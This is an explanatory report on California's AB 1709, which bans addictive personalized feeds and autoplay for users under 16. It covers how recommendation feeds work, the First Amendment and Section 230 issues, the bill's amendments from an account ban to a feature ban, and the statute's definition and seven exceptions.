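# California's ban on addictive feeds for users under 16 (AB 1709)

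## Background: personalized feeds and how courts review laws about speech

Assembly Bill 1709 (AB 1709) is a California law that forbids online platforms to give anyone under 16 an "addictive feed," which is roughly a stream of other people's posts that the platform selects or ranks using data about the user. The ban also covers autoplay and any other feature that the state's Attorney General adds by regulation. Platforms must take "reasonable measures" to keep these features away from under-16s, and only the Attorney General or a local public prosecutor can sue a platform that fails to, according to the bill record in CalMatters' *AB 1709* (2026). The law is stricter than SB 976, a 2024 law that lets platforms give minors such a feed if a parent consents.

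Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1709 on September 10, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. It was one of 13 children's online protection bills he signed that day, as Wiener reported in *Newsom signed 13 new laws to protect kids from technology* (2026). Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal, a Democrat from Long Beach, wrote AB 1709, and no legislator voted against it, according to MyNewsLA's *Newsom Signs Legislation Banning Addictive Social Media* (2026). Other bills in the package limit the time minors can spend with AI chatbots, put a four-year moratorium on chatbot toys for children under 16, and expose large social media companies to penalties of up to $1 million per child if their negligence harms children. Weeks before the signing, Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by California and other states that it deliberately designed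 features to addict children, according to ABC News' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids from risks* (2026).

Newsom presented AB 1709 as a law about "the features themselves", not a ban on social media. Lecher reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had urged a veto, arguing that the bill defines those features so broadly that it amounts to a full ban for under-16s. Who is right depends largely on what a personalized feed is and how much of a service like TikTok remains without it.

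### How a platform makes a personalized feed

A personalized feed is a stream of posts or videos that a platform chooses or ranks for each user based on data about that user. This is the companies' term, and it covers most of what the California statutes call an addictive feed. TikTok's main screen, the For You feed, is an example. Instagram, which once showed users only photos from friends they followed, now also shows them short videos from people they have never heard of.

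Much of what the public knows about how personalized feeds work comes from the litigation over the 2024 law. Engineers and expert witnesses for Google (which owns YouTube), Meta and TikTok described the companies' systems in written declarations. Judge Edward Davila of the US District Court for the Northern District of California summarized the steps these systems share in his *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026).

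A personalized feed starts with a pool of everything the platform could show. On YouTube, that pool is about 20 billion videos, and users upload hundreds of hours more every minute. No one could sort through it all, and most of it wouldn't interest any given viewer.

The next step is content moderation, in which the company removes posts that break its own rules, or keeps some of them with a label or a lower priority. Meta calls its rules Community Standards, while TikTok and YouTube call theirs Community Guidelines. People at each company wrote the rules, which apply no matter who is watching. For instance, Meta filters out sexual images, YouTube removes videos that promote voter suppression, and TikTok keeps any video that violates its guidelines out of the pool for the For You feed.

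The next step is the first to depend on the individual user. For each remaining post, statistical models estimate how likely the user is to react in particular ways. An expert witness for Meta said that the company predicts, among other things, the probability that a user will like a post, comment on it or finish a video, and that other companies in the industry use similar models. The estimates are based on the user's past activity on the platform and on demographic data. They can also take into account the user's location and the length of the videos the user tends to watch.

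Finally, the platform combines the predictions into a single score for each post and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. What the user then watches, skips or likes becomes data for the next round of predictions.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a skateboarding clip and a bread-baking lesson have both passed moderation, and two users, Ana and Ben, open the app. The platform multiplies the chance of a like by 1, the chance of a comment by 5 and the chance of watching to the end by 2, then adds up the results. (Real systems use more predictions and may combine them in more complicated ways.)

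| User and video | p(like) | p(comment) | p(completion) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, skateboarding | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.30 + 0.10 + 1.60 = 2.00 |
| Ana, baking | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.50 = 0.65 |
| Ben, skateboarding | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.10 + 0.10 + 1.40 = 1.60 |
| Ben, baking | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.20 + 1.00 + 0.90 = 2.10 |

Ana's feed opens with a skateboarding clip and Ben's with a bread-baking lesson. Although Ben is more likely to finish the skateboarding clip (70%) than the baking lesson (45%), baking comes first for him because he often comments on baking videos, and this platform counts a comment as five likes. If its engineers cut that weight from 5 to 1, Ben's scores become 1.52 for skateboarding and 1.30 for baking, so skateboarding moves ahead of baking in his feed, while Ana's order stays the same.

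The probabilities come from data about Ben, but people at the company decide which reactions to predict and how much weight to give each one. They can make these decisions without having an opinion about bread. The central legal dispute over these laws is whether such decisions are speech by the company.

The two sides also describe the purpose of the score differently. YouTube's vice president of engineering told the court that its system is "optimized for long-term user satisfaction". California's legislature declared in the opening findings of AB 1709 that platforms intentionally design such features to maximize engagement, meaning users' time and activity on the service. The arithmetic alone can't show which description is right, because a high chance that Ana finishes a video is evidence both that she will enjoy it and that she will still be on the app a minute later.

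A chronological feed of followed accounts requires no predictions. Suppose Ana and Ben both follow the skateboarder and the baker. If the skateboarder posts at four o'clock and the baker posts at five, both users see the baker's post first because it is newer. The only information the platform uses about each user is the list of accounts they chose to follow. Strangers' videos appear only if a followed account shares them, and a user who has caught up with the day's posts finds nothing new.

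Meta says teenagers would lose something by such a change because the company also uses personalization to deliver age-appropriate content to them, as spokesperson Jim Cullinan told the Associated Press on the day of the signing. That is plausible for a system that already uses age in its predictions, but a platform can also screen out adult material by age alone, without a record of what the user has watched.

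Three other design features are often discussed alongside the feed. Autoplay starts the next video without any action by the user. Infinite scroll loads more posts whenever the user nears the bottom of the page. Notifications alert the user to a new like, message or post and draw the user back to the app. AB 1709's operative text names only addictive feeds and autoplay, although press reports, including MyNewsLA's, often list infinite scroll among the features it prohibits. The legislature's findings mention both infinite scroll and notifications.

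### When the First Amendment applies, and how hard courts look

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government, including the states, from abridging the freedom of speech. Both companies and individuals can invoke it. But it applies only if a law restricts expression, and many laws that bind publishers do not, such as the requirement that newspapers pay their staff the minimum wage.

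A feed consists of other people's posts, so to claim protection for the feed itself, a platform has to show that its way of selecting and arranging them is expressive, meaning that it conveys a message of the platform's own. Courts protect a newspaper editor's choice of what to print, for example, and parade organizers' choice of who may march. Justice Samuel Alito of the Supreme Court has given chronological order as an example of an arrangement that is not expressive. Judges have found personalized feeds hard to classify because they are neither an editor's page nor a list by date. Freedom of speech also includes a right to receive information, so a platform can argue that a law burdens its users even if the platform itself is not speaking.

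In such a case, the challenger must first make at least a colorable (that is, plausible) claim that the law infringes or threatens its First Amendment rights. If it does, the burden of proof shifts to the government, which must justify the restriction.

How strong a justification courts require depends on the kind of law. Strict scrutiny is the harshest test, and courts generally apply it to content-based laws, which single out speech for its subject or message. The state must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, so that no less restrictive measure would work as well. Most laws fail this test. Intermediate scrutiny applies to content-neutral laws, such as a limit on loudspeaker volume that applies whatever the speaker says. The state must show an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and the law must not burden substantially more speech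 than necessary. If a law does not restrict expression, courts ordinarily require only a rational connection to a legitimate purpose, and the state nearly always wins.

Lawyers therefore fight hard over whether a law is content-based. A law against showing teenagers videos about dieting plainly would be, while a law against ranking videos of any kind by watch history mentions no topic, which helps the state. The companies nevertheless argued in their complaints against the 2024 law that it is a content-based restriction as applied to them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Sue California Over Social Media Access Law* (2025). California's legislature seems to have prepared for the harsher test, strict scrutiny, which requires a "compelling interest". In its findings in AB 1709, the legislature uses that phrase to describe its interest in protecting children from products that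 exploit their developmental vulnerabilities, though courts do not have to accept that description.

### Facial and as-applied challenges, and preliminary injunctions

A company can challenge a law on its face or as applied to itself. In a facial challenge, the plaintiff asks the court to hold the law invalid in general. Under the First Amendment, the plaintiff must show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones, so the judge needs to know what range of services the law reaches and how they work. TikTok, for example, can explain its For You feed in great detail, but it is poorly placed to explain the feed of every other app that California's definition might cover. In an as-applied challenge, the plaintiff argues only that the state cannot constitutionally enforce the law against that plaintiff, on the facts of its own product. The evidence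 is easier to gather, but a ruling about For You would not automatically free other apps from the law.

Lawsuits of this kind can take years, and a company that waits for a final judgment must obey the law in the meantime or risk penalties. It can therefore ask for a preliminary injunction, a court order that blocks enforcement while the case goes on. Judges treat this as an extraordinary remedy. The plaintiff must show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships tips in its favor, and that an injunction is in the public interest. When the government is a party, the last two requirements merge into one. Judges consider likelihood of success first, and if the plaintiff fails to show it, they can deny the injunction without considering the other requirements.

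A ruling on a preliminary injunction is partly a prediction of who will win the case, based on an early and incomplete record. After hearing more evidence, the judge can still strike down a law they refused to block or uphold one they blocked. News reports that a court has "upheld" a law at this stage usually overstate the ruling.

### Section 230

The companies also rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, a federal statute that protects online services from being treated as the publisher of what others post. A person defamed in a Facebook post, for example, can sue its author but generally not Meta. Because federal law overrides conflicting state law, platforms can also use Section 230 to challenge state statutes. Google, Meta and TikTok all do so in the suits they filed against AB 1709 in November 2026, according to Newsday's *Google, Meta and TikTok sue California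 over law designed to protect children* (2026).

This argument is in tension with the constitutional one, because a company stresses that the posts belong to someone else when it invokes Section 230, but that the feed is its own expression when it invokes the First Amendment. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, a commentary on these cases by the law firm Crowell & Moring, argues that a platform that adds its own material to users' posts may lose some Section 230 protection, but that the additions should then count as its speech under the First Amendment. The firm's lawyers doubt that courts will accept this trade-off, because Davila declined in August 2026 to treat the companies' personalized feeds as expressive. If other judges follow, a platform's ranking could be too much its own work for Section 230 to protect and still not count as speech.

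## From parental consent in 2024 to a ban for under-16s in 2026

The law that Davila was reviewing in August 2026 is SB 976, the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act. Newsom signed it on September 20, 2024, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs landmark bill to protect kids from social media addiction* (2024). Senator Nancy Skinner, a Democrat from Berkeley, wrote it. Its sponsor was Attorney General Rob Bonta, as the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta’s Sponsored Bill to Protect Children from Social Media Addiction* (2024) notes. (In California, a bill's author is the legislator who carries it, and its sponsors are the officials or outside groups that promote it.)

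AB 1709 adds a stricter rule for younger children in a different code without repealing or amending SB 976, so platforms will have to follow both laws in 2027.

### The 2024 law

SB 976 lets parents decide whether their child gets a personalized feed. A platform may not provide an addictive feed to a user it knows is under 18 unless it has obtained "verifiable parental consent", according to Public.Law's *Health and Safety Code section 27001*. Through the end of 2026, the rule applies only if the platform has "actual knowledge" that the user is a minor, so a platform that doesn't know a user's age can treat that user as an adult.

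Starting January 1, 2027, a platform must have "reasonably determined" that a user is not a minor before it can provide an addictive feed without a parent's consent. In 2026, a platform can show a personalized feed to a 14-year-old who never gave her age, as long as it has no actual knowledge that she is a child. In 2027, it needs a reasonable basis for treating her as an adult. The change also affects adults, because a platform can't separate adults from children without determining the age of both.

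What counts as reasonable depends partly on rules that the Attorney General must adopt by the same date. Bonta's office published proposed rules on May 15, 2026, and began reviewing the public comments it received over a 45-day period, according to the California Attorney General's *Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976)* (2026). Under SB 976, platforms that collect information to determine age or verify consent may use it only to comply with the law, and they must delete it immediately afterward unless another law requires them to keep it.

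A parent's consent does not end the platform's duties. Public.Law's *Health and Safety Code section 27002* sets out five controls that a platform must offer to the verified parent of a minor:

- The parent can block access and notifications during chosen hours. Unless the parent changes the setting, the platform limits access between midnight and 6 a.m.
- The parent can cap the child's daily time on an addictive feed. The default is one hour.
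- The parent can hide the number of likes and other feedback on posts in that feed. The platform hides them by default.
- The parent can require the app to open on a feed that uses no information about the child other than age.
- The parent can make the account private, so that only the child's connections can see or respond to what the child posts. This too is on by default.

The section specifies "on by default" for every control except the one for the opening feed. Pluribus News' *Newsom signs social media algorithm bill* reported that SB 976 requires platforms to give teenagers chronological feeds by default. Children whose parents have not consented get roughly that, but because of the consent rule in section 27001. The opening-feed control matters mainly to parents who do consent. They can let a 16-year-old use the personalized feed and still have the app open on posts that aren't ranked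 for her. The one-hour cap also takes effect only after consent, so a parent who consents and changes nothing else allows an hour a day.

SB 976 also bars platforms from sending notifications to minors without parental consent between midnight and 6 a.m., and between 8 a.m. and 3 p.m. on weekdays from September through May. Like the rule on feeds, this one applies until 2027 only when the platform has actual knowledge that a user is a minor. Starting in 2027, the platform must determine whether the user is a minor.

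The 2024 law also requires platforms to publish each year how many minors use the service, how many of them have a parent's consent for an addictive feed, and how many have the controls switched on or off. Courts have blocked this requirement, along with the notification limits and the hidden like counts, while litigation continues. The figures would show how often parents consent, which matters for judging a law that relies on consent.

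Under the rest of the chapter, which LegalFina's *Section § 27000* reproduces, a platform may refuse to serve minors, but it may not degrade the service or raise the price because a family uses its rights under the law, except as the law requires. A parent who consents to an addictive feed does not give up any claim over harm to the child's mental health. The law does not require a platform to show parents what is in their child's account. Only the Attorney General can enforce SB 976.

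New York's legislature had passed the country's first ban on addictive feeds, the Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act, earlier in 2024. Pluribus News described Skinner's bill, which she and Bonta had announced that January, as "nearly identical". Both states made a non-personalized feed the default for minors and let a parent override it. The tech industry, ACLU California Action and LGBTQ advocacy groups opposed the California bill, and many of the same organizations opposed AB 1709 two years later.

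### The April 2026 bill and the Australian model

AB 1709 began on February 4, 2026 as one sentence stating the legislature's intent to set a minimum age for social media accounts. According to the versions collected by CalMatters, Lowenthal added a ban on accounts for under-16s on March 19 but left the penalties blank. On April 14 he added definitions, a long list of findings and an e-Safety Advisory Commission, and on April 23 he filled in the dollar amounts of the penalties.

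The April bill was much blunter than SB 976. A platform that offered an addictive feed as a significant part of its service could not let anyone under 16 create or keep an account, even with parental consent, and had to delete their existing accounts. This applied whether or not the child personally received an addictive feed. The bill did not cover platforms with chronological feeds, and children could still view posts on covered platforms without logging in, as the California State Assembly's *AB 1709 (Lowenthal, et al.)* (2026) pointed out.

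The bill was modeled on Australia's law, which has banned social media accounts for under-16s since December 2025. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1709 (Lowenthal)* (2026) presented the bill as part of a movement that also included Indonesia, Denmark, France and several other countries that had adopted or were considering age limits. Australia applies its ban to specific platforms, including Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat and Reddit. California's bill instead covered platforms that used an addictive feed, a test taken from SB 976.

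Early results from Australia's ban supported arguments on both sides. Committee staff in California reported that the ban had led platforms to terminate 4.7 million accounts belonging to 2.5 million children. Opponents cited a March 2026 update from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, which suggested that about seven in ten under-16s who had accounts before the ban still had them. Both figures can be right, because a child who loses one account may have another or open a new one.

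### The case for the bill

Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal's argument starts with teenagers' mental health. *Lowenthal Introduces Assembly Bill 1709 to Ensure Stronger Protections for Children Online*, from his office, reports that teenage depression has nearly doubled since 2014, that teenage suicide rose by 62% between 2007 and 2021, and that American teenagers spend an average of five hours a day on social media. His office calls social media a leading cause of these trends, but the figures show only that the problems grew at the same time as social media. The Assembly privacy committee, whose analysis favored the bill, acknowledged that researchers disagree considerably about the size of the effect.

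Lowenthal also argued that companies should share the job of protecting children, which he thought now fell on families alone. He said the bill targeted harmful product design and had nothing to do with speech or content. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, co-sponsored the bill. On the day of the Senate vote, its founder, Jim Steyer, said: "Parents cannot out-parent an algorithm built in a lab to keep kids scrolling." In the same statement, Common Sense Media (2026) compared the companies to the tobacco industry and argued that the companies' own documents, made public in lawsuits, proved they had engineered their products to hook children.

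If Steyer is right, a consent law gives the decision to the wrong person. Jonathan Haidt, the social psychologist who wrote *The Anxious Generation*, and his colleague Ravi Iyer gave another reason to doubt consent in a letter included in CalMatters' bill record. They wrote that families are caught in a "collective action trap" that none can escape alone. A parent who refuses consent under SB 976 protects one child, but that child may then be the only one in class without the feed. A rule for everyone under 16 avoids this problem. This is a good argument against relying on individual consent, but it does not settle whether the rule should cover accounts or only certain features.

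Haidt and Iyer preferred restricting accounts. They wrote that a child without an account could still search YouTube or Reddit and watch whatever a teacher assigned, but could not compare the popularity of her pictures with other people's, receive tailored late-night notifications or get private messages from strangers.

### The objections, and EPIC's alternative

Opposition to the bill was unusually broad. NetChoice and TechNet, two industry associations, argued that the effects of social media vary among teenagers and that a ban would push them toward less safe sites. Civil liberties groups objected to the loss of speech and anonymity. The Trevor Project, which works to prevent suicide among LGBTQ young people, acknowledged that social media can cause harm but warned that some of these young people have a supportive community only online.

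The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1709 (Lowenthal)* (2026) also cited Erwin Chemerinsky, a constitutional scholar who called the bill's goal laudable but wrote in an op-ed that copying Australia ignored the First Amendment, a critical difference between the two places.

Among the bill's critics, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) came closest to predicting the final law. EPIC is a nonprofit that wanted stronger regulation and had defended SB 976 in court. In a June 18 letter to the Senate's privacy committee, *AB 1709 (Lowenthal)* (2026), EPIC offered to support the bill if legislators replaced the account ban with a ban on addictive features.

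EPIC's legal argument was that the bill restricted far more speech than it needed to. If Instagram switched off personalized ranking for every user under 16 but kept it for adults, it would still have to delete all those children's accounts, because an addictive feed would remain a significant part of its service. The ban would then no longer be protecting those children from the feed. Even under intermediate scrutiny, EPIC expected courts to notice that the state could use a much narrower rule that forbade the addictive features themselves.

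Staff of the Assembly Judiciary Committee, however, had assumed that a platform could comply by creating youth accounts without the feed, according to EPIC. Lowenthal's office had also told the public that companies could redesign their interfaces. EPIC found nothing in the text that allowed separate youth accounts. Senate Judiciary staff agreed that the bill kept under-16s off any platform with an addictive feed for any of its users, but thought a company might offer a wholly separate version for children.

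EPIC also argued that the account ban would do too little. Companies can recognize a returning visitor by a device identifier and personalize videos for someone who has never logged in. A 13-year-old without an account could therefore lose contact with her friends on the platform and the ability to post, but still get autoplay and a ranked feed. This is a serious problem for Haidt and Iyer's position, because they had presented logged-out access as the harmless part of social media.

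EPIC proposed four changes to SB 976. The Attorney General could add features to the prohibited list. Platforms would turn these features off by default and turn them on only for adults who asked. Companies could not pester users into asking. The parental consent exception would be removed, because EPIC thought it forced parents to act as enforcers and left children unprotected whenever a parent gave in.

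### The summer amendments

Lowenthal had agreed to amend the bill by the time of the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing on June 30, and the new text appeared on July 9. The committee's analysis credits "good faith stakeholder concerns" without naming EPIC or anyone else. Under the new text, a covered platform may not provide an addictive feature to a user under 16, but it may let that user have an account without such features. Platforms that choose not to offer such accounts must still delete the accounts of users under 16.

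The legislature adopted part of EPIC's plan. It banned features, gave the Attorney General power to ban more, and allowed no exception for parental consent. It did not extend the rule to 16- and 17-year-olds, switch the features off by default for adults, or forbid companies from nagging users. It put the new rules in a separate chapter and left SB 976 unchanged.

The July text also cut the list of addictive features to feeds, autoplay and any others the Attorney General adds. The April definition had included notifications, "endless scrolls" and anything that learns from a user's behavior to prolong use. Lowenthal's question-and-answer page, written for the earlier bill, lists endless scrolling, which may be why press reports in September did too.

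Two other changes drew less attention. The draft the committee approved on June 30 would have covered only social media platforms unless the Attorney General added other services. The printed bill instead kept the broader April wording, which covers any website or app with an addictive feature as a significant part of its service. The July text also dropped a section barring platforms from using age-check data for advertising, profiling or recommendations. SB 976 still restricts information that platforms collect to comply with it, but AB 1709 no longer has its own such rule.

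In August legislators revised the role and membership of the e-Safety Advisory Commission. Under the April bill, the commission would have advised the Attorney General on enforcement, and staff of the Senate Appropriations Committee warned that this might conflict with the state's own enforcement and litigation. The August 13 version made the commission purely advisory, specified that its advice is not that of any state agency, and removed the requirement that the Attorney General consult it before making rules. Amendments on August 28 raised its membership from five to seven, four of them appointed by the governor, and required at least one member with experience in LGBTQ civil rights or policy on LGBTQ youth. Unlike Australia's eSafety Commissioner, which is a regulator, California's commission can only give advice and report each year to the legislature and the governor.

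The official record of votes, available from CalMatters and, through the end of August, from LegiScan's *CA AB1709* (2026), shows how little resistance either version met:

| Date in 2026 | Body | Vote | Rule for under-16s |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 16 | Assembly privacy committee | 13–1 | No accounts |
| April 21 | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 10–0 | No accounts |
| May 14 | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 13–1 | No accounts |
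| May 28 | Full Assembly | 76–0 | No accounts |
| June 22 | Senate privacy committee | 7–0 | No accounts |
| June 30 | Senate Judiciary Committee | 13–0 | Change to a ban on features |
| August 13 | Senate Appropriations Committee | 4–0 | No addictive features |
| August 31 | Full Senate | 39–0 | No addictive features |
| August 31 | Full Assembly, on the Senate's changes | 78–0 | No addictive features |

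The two dissenters in committee, Assemblymembers Macedo and Tangipa, both voted for the bill on the Assembly floor in May. Thirty-nine Democrats and nine Republicans put their names to it, according to LegiScan. The Assembly therefore approved two quite different laws within about three months with no floor votes against either, which suggests that members cared more about acting on the problem than about whether to restrict accounts or features.

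The groups supporting and opposing the bill changed between April and August. In April its sponsors were Common Sense Media, the Organization for Social Media Safety and the California Commission on the Status of Women and Girls, a state body. By August 28 the commission was listed among the opponents, and the Senate's analysis of that date gives no reason for the switch. The Trevor Project, which opposed the bill in June, was missing from the Senate's August lists of opponents. Supporters included the American Academy of Pediatrics' California branch, the California Catholic Conference and the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department. ACLU California Action and the main industry associations stayed opposed. The industry letter that the Senate printed in late August still included the objection that the bill "completely cuts off access", which describes the April bill much better than the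 one the Senate was about to pass.

Some of the law's own language is also out of date. One of AB 1709's opening findings describes "a minimum age requirement for social media use" as reasonable and evidence-based, although the operative sections no longer set one. The new chapter is still headed "Covered Platform Age Restriction". EPIC had sent legislators a replacement for that finding, which would have defended a prohibition on addictive feeds and related features. It had also warned that judges were likely to see a law as a ban if it looked like one and its backers marketed it as one.

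A company that wants to portray AB 1709 as an attempt to keep children off social media can now quote the legislature's findings. But findings do not change what a statute forbids, and a court would look first at the section that expressly permits accounts.

### Is the amended law still a ban?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) thinks the compromise changed nothing important. It argues that the definition of an addictive feed covers nearly every working recommendation system, because it includes posts that a platform selects even partly using information from the user. EFF says almost every major service relies on such systems, so under-16s will lose access to these services "as they currently exist". In its view, a version without recommendations would not solve the problem, because recommendations are how people find speech and reach an audience with their own.

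In its first step, EFF overstates the law by listing "who a user follows" among the inputs that make a feed addictive. The law exempts posts by an author the user has expressly asked to see, as long as the platform doesn't also rank them by other information about the user or autoplay audio or video. A 14-year-old can therefore keep an account, follow her friends and read their posts in chronological order. She can also exchange private messages, and she can search if the platform doesn't keep her search terms linked to her. EFF is more accurate about likes and stated interests, which a platform generally can't use to choose posts for her.

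An app that teenagers use mainly to keep up with people they know will lose less of what it offers than one built around videos from strangers, such as TikTok, which would be very different without its For You feed.

EFF's second step depends on what the companies do. AB 1709 allows them to offer accounts without addictive features but doesn't require it, and a company that finds the redesign too expensive can delete its younger users' accounts instead. Florida is a discouraging precedent. Its law bars children under 14 from accounts on platforms with addictive features and requires parental consent at 14 and 15. According to EPIC, companies there have deleted or suspended underage accounts and kept the features. If they do the same in California, the law will in practice ban 14-year-olds from those platforms.

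The legislature found that getting young users to spend time on their platforms has been a central business objective for social media companies. If so, the companies have a motive to keep a 14-year-old on a plainer version of the app until she turns 16. Senate Judiciary staff also thought the new approach made the bill easier to defend in court, because children of all ages could use the same platform and see the same posts with the features turned off.

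EFF also complained that AB 1709 conflicts with SB 976. The two laws overlap awkwardly, with different age limits and separate enforcement rules, but a platform can obey both by following the stricter one. The consent provision in SB 976 is an exception to that law's own ban, so it doesn't give parents a right to an addictive feed that another law forbids. SB 976 also states that its protections add to those in other laws.

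### What applies at each age in 2027

A parent's consent will therefore no longer permit an addictive feed for a child under 16. It will still do so at 16 and 17, when only SB 976 restricts the feed. Unless a court intervenes, the two laws together produce these rules for covered platforms from January 1, 2027:

| | Under 16 | 16 to 17 | 18 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addictive feed | Forbidden | Lawful only with verifiable parental consent | Lawful once the platform has determined the user's age |
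| Autoplay | Forbidden | Lawful after an age check | Lawful after an age check |
| Effect of a parent's consent | Cannot permit an addictive feed or autoplay | Permits the feed, for one hour a day unless the parent changes the limit | None needed |
| Account | Lawful without addictive features, if the platform offers one | Lawful, if the platform accepts minors | Lawful |
| Search, posts from followed accounts and private messages | Lawful within the exceptions to the definition | Lawful | Lawful |
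| Private account and overnight limit on access | On by default, under a parent's control | On by default, under a parent's control | Do not apply |

If a 15-year-old's mother consented to a personalized feed in 2026, the platform must turn off that feed and autoplay on January 1, even if the mother objects. It may keep the account open or delete it. Once the child turns 16, AB 1709 no longer prohibits the feed, and the platform can restore it with the mother's consent.

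## What counts as an addictive feed

AB 1709 and SB 976 both restrict "addictive feeds" and define the term in almost the same words. AB 1709's definition, in section 22682(b) of the Business and Professions Code, has a broad opening clause and seven exceptions. The opening clause covers nearly any ranking of other people's posts that uses data about the viewer, so what an app can still show a 14-year-old depends mostly on the exceptions.

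The California Senate Judiciary Committee published the clause and all seven exceptions in June 2026, along with the amendments that turned the account ban into a ban on features. The enacted version in CalMatters' bill record opens with the same words, and the definition in New York's SAFE for Kids Act, as the New York State Senate published it, opens with nearly the same ones.

### The opening clause

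The clause covers a website, online service or app, "or a portion thereof", so one tab can be an addictive feed even if the rest of the app is not. For example, TikTok could remove the For You tab for a 14-year-old but keep her inbox and her access to friends' profiles.

The feed must contain "multiple pieces of media". SB 976 defines media as text, audio, an image or a video, so a series of short written posts can meet this requirement, just as a series of videos can. A single item isn't enough, so if a friend sends Ana a link that opens one video, with nothing suggested beside or after it, she hasn't received a feed.

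Users must have "generated or shared" the media. This excludes whatever the company running the service makes itself, such as a newspaper's articles or a studio's films, but includes readers' comments under those articles. A newspaper that ordered the comments by each reader's history could be running an addictive feed on part of its site, though whether it would then be a covered platform is a separate question. The word "shared" covers media that users post but didn't make, such as a film clip posted by a fan.

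The items may appear "either concurrently or sequentially", which covers both a grid of videos, as on YouTube's home page, and one video at a time, as on TikTok. A platform therefore can't argue that an app with only one video on the screen never shows "multiple pieces".

The platform must have "recommended, selected, or prioritized" the media for display. Material that a user finds by opening a friend's profile and scrolling down generally doesn't count. Putting posts in date order is arguably a way of prioritizing them, but date order alone doesn't meet the definition, because the date of a post is not information about the viewer.

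The last element mostly determines whether a feed counts as addictive. The platform must have made its choice "in whole or in part" on information that the user provided or that is "otherwise associated with the user or the user's device". That includes what Ana typed when she signed up, what she liked, how long she watched, where she is, which phone she uses, and anything the company inferred or bought about her. One such input among hundreds is enough. Information about the post itself or about the audience as a whole, such as the total number of views or an editor's decision to pick the post, doesn't count.

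Content moderation also falls outside the definition, because a platform can enforce its own rules without using any information about the viewer. Moderation policies therefore need no exception, and none of the seven mentions them, although Davila described them as explicitly exempt from SB 976 in his August 2026 order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

The state has sometimes described the clause more narrowly than it reads. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2025), an earlier challenge to SB 976 by the industry association NetChoice, Judge Ryan Nelson wrote for the Ninth Circuit. He reported the Attorney General's view that an addictive feed relies on "the user's unique information and online activity", but he quoted no such limit from the statute. A home city and a phone model are associated with the user or the device, but they are neither unique to the user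 nor online activity, so a platform that relied on the Attorney General's description would be taking a risk.

### The seven exceptions

A feed that meets every part of the opening clause still escapes the definition if it fits one of these exceptions:

1. The platform uses information that it does not persistently associate with the user or device and that does not concern the user's previous interactions with other people's media. For example, a site could guess a visitor's city from the internet connection, show posts about tonight's storm there, and discard the guess.
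2. The platform uses search terms that it does not persistently associate with the user or device. Ana types "fractions" and gets videos about fractions, and the platform keeps no record linking the query to her.
3. The platform uses privacy or accessibility settings that the user chose, technical information about the device, or device signals about whether the user is a minor. It could favor captioned videos for a deaf user who has switched captions on.
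4. The user "expressly and unambiguously requested" particular media, or media by a particular author, creator or poster. Following the skateboarder's account is such a request. So is asking the platform to block the skateboarder's posts or move them up or down.
5. The media are direct, private communications between users. An app could put the friend Ben writes to most at the top of his inbox.
6. The platform shows only the next item in an existing sequence from the same author or source. A teacher uploads ten numbered chemistry lessons, and after lesson three the app offers lesson four.
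7. The platform has to select or rank the media that way to comply with state or federal law. If a statute required platforms to keep gambling promotions away from minors, a platform could use a child's age to remove them.

The exception for information not tied to the user applies only if the information is not persistently associated with the user and does not concern the user's previous interactions. Suppose an app records which clips a child lingers on, uses that record to build her feed for one evening, and deletes it when she closes the app. The exception doesn't apply because the record, though temporary, concerns her previous interactions. The April version of AB 1709 lacked the condition about previous interactions and would have allowed this feed. The California State Assembly's analysis of that version nevertheless called the language "virtually identical" to SB 976's. The June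 amendments restored the condition.

New York's rules state the same test in reverse. According to Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*, a feed there counts as addictive if the platform uses persistent information or previous interactions, including interactions on other platforms. California's text does not mention other platforms, but it also does not limit "previous interactions" to one app, so data about what a teenager watched elsewhere probably counts.

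The exception for search results depends on whether the platform keeps the search terms linked to the user, regardless of how it uses them later. At least on a literal reading, a platform that stores Ana's queries so that she can repeat them next week loses the exception for the results she sees today. A search for one named video might still qualify under the exception for express requests, but a search for "fractions" is harder to fit there because she hasn't asked for a particular video.

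The exception for device signals partly addresses the companies' complaint that they could no longer choose age-appropriate material for teenagers. Davila pointed out in a footnote that the exception appears to exempt feeds that rely on a device's signal that the user is a minor. A birth date that a child typed at sign-up is not a device signal, so a platform that wanted to filter by it would need another exception, most likely the one for complying with the law.

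Requests have to be for an item or an author, not a topic. If a 14-year-old ticks "astronomy" on a list of interests, the platform can't fill her feed with astronomy posts on that basis. She can follow astronomers or search for the word each time. The rule is less clear for communities where many people post under a shared heading, as on Reddit, because a community isn't an author. A company could argue that a member who joins has requested every post in it, but the word "specific" in the exception makes that argument weak.

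### What happens when videos play by themselves

The exceptions for requested media and for sequences also require that audio and video not start automatically. Text posts and photographs can appear without a tap. Say Ben follows twelve bakers and his app shows their videos newest first. If he has to tap each video to play it, the feed is exempt. If each video starts as he scrolls to it, the feed loses the exception even though the ranking is the same. It then falls under the opening clause, because the list of accounts he follows is information he provided.

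The same is true of the chemistry lessons. The app may offer lesson four, but if it starts the lesson automatically, the exception for sequences no longer applies.

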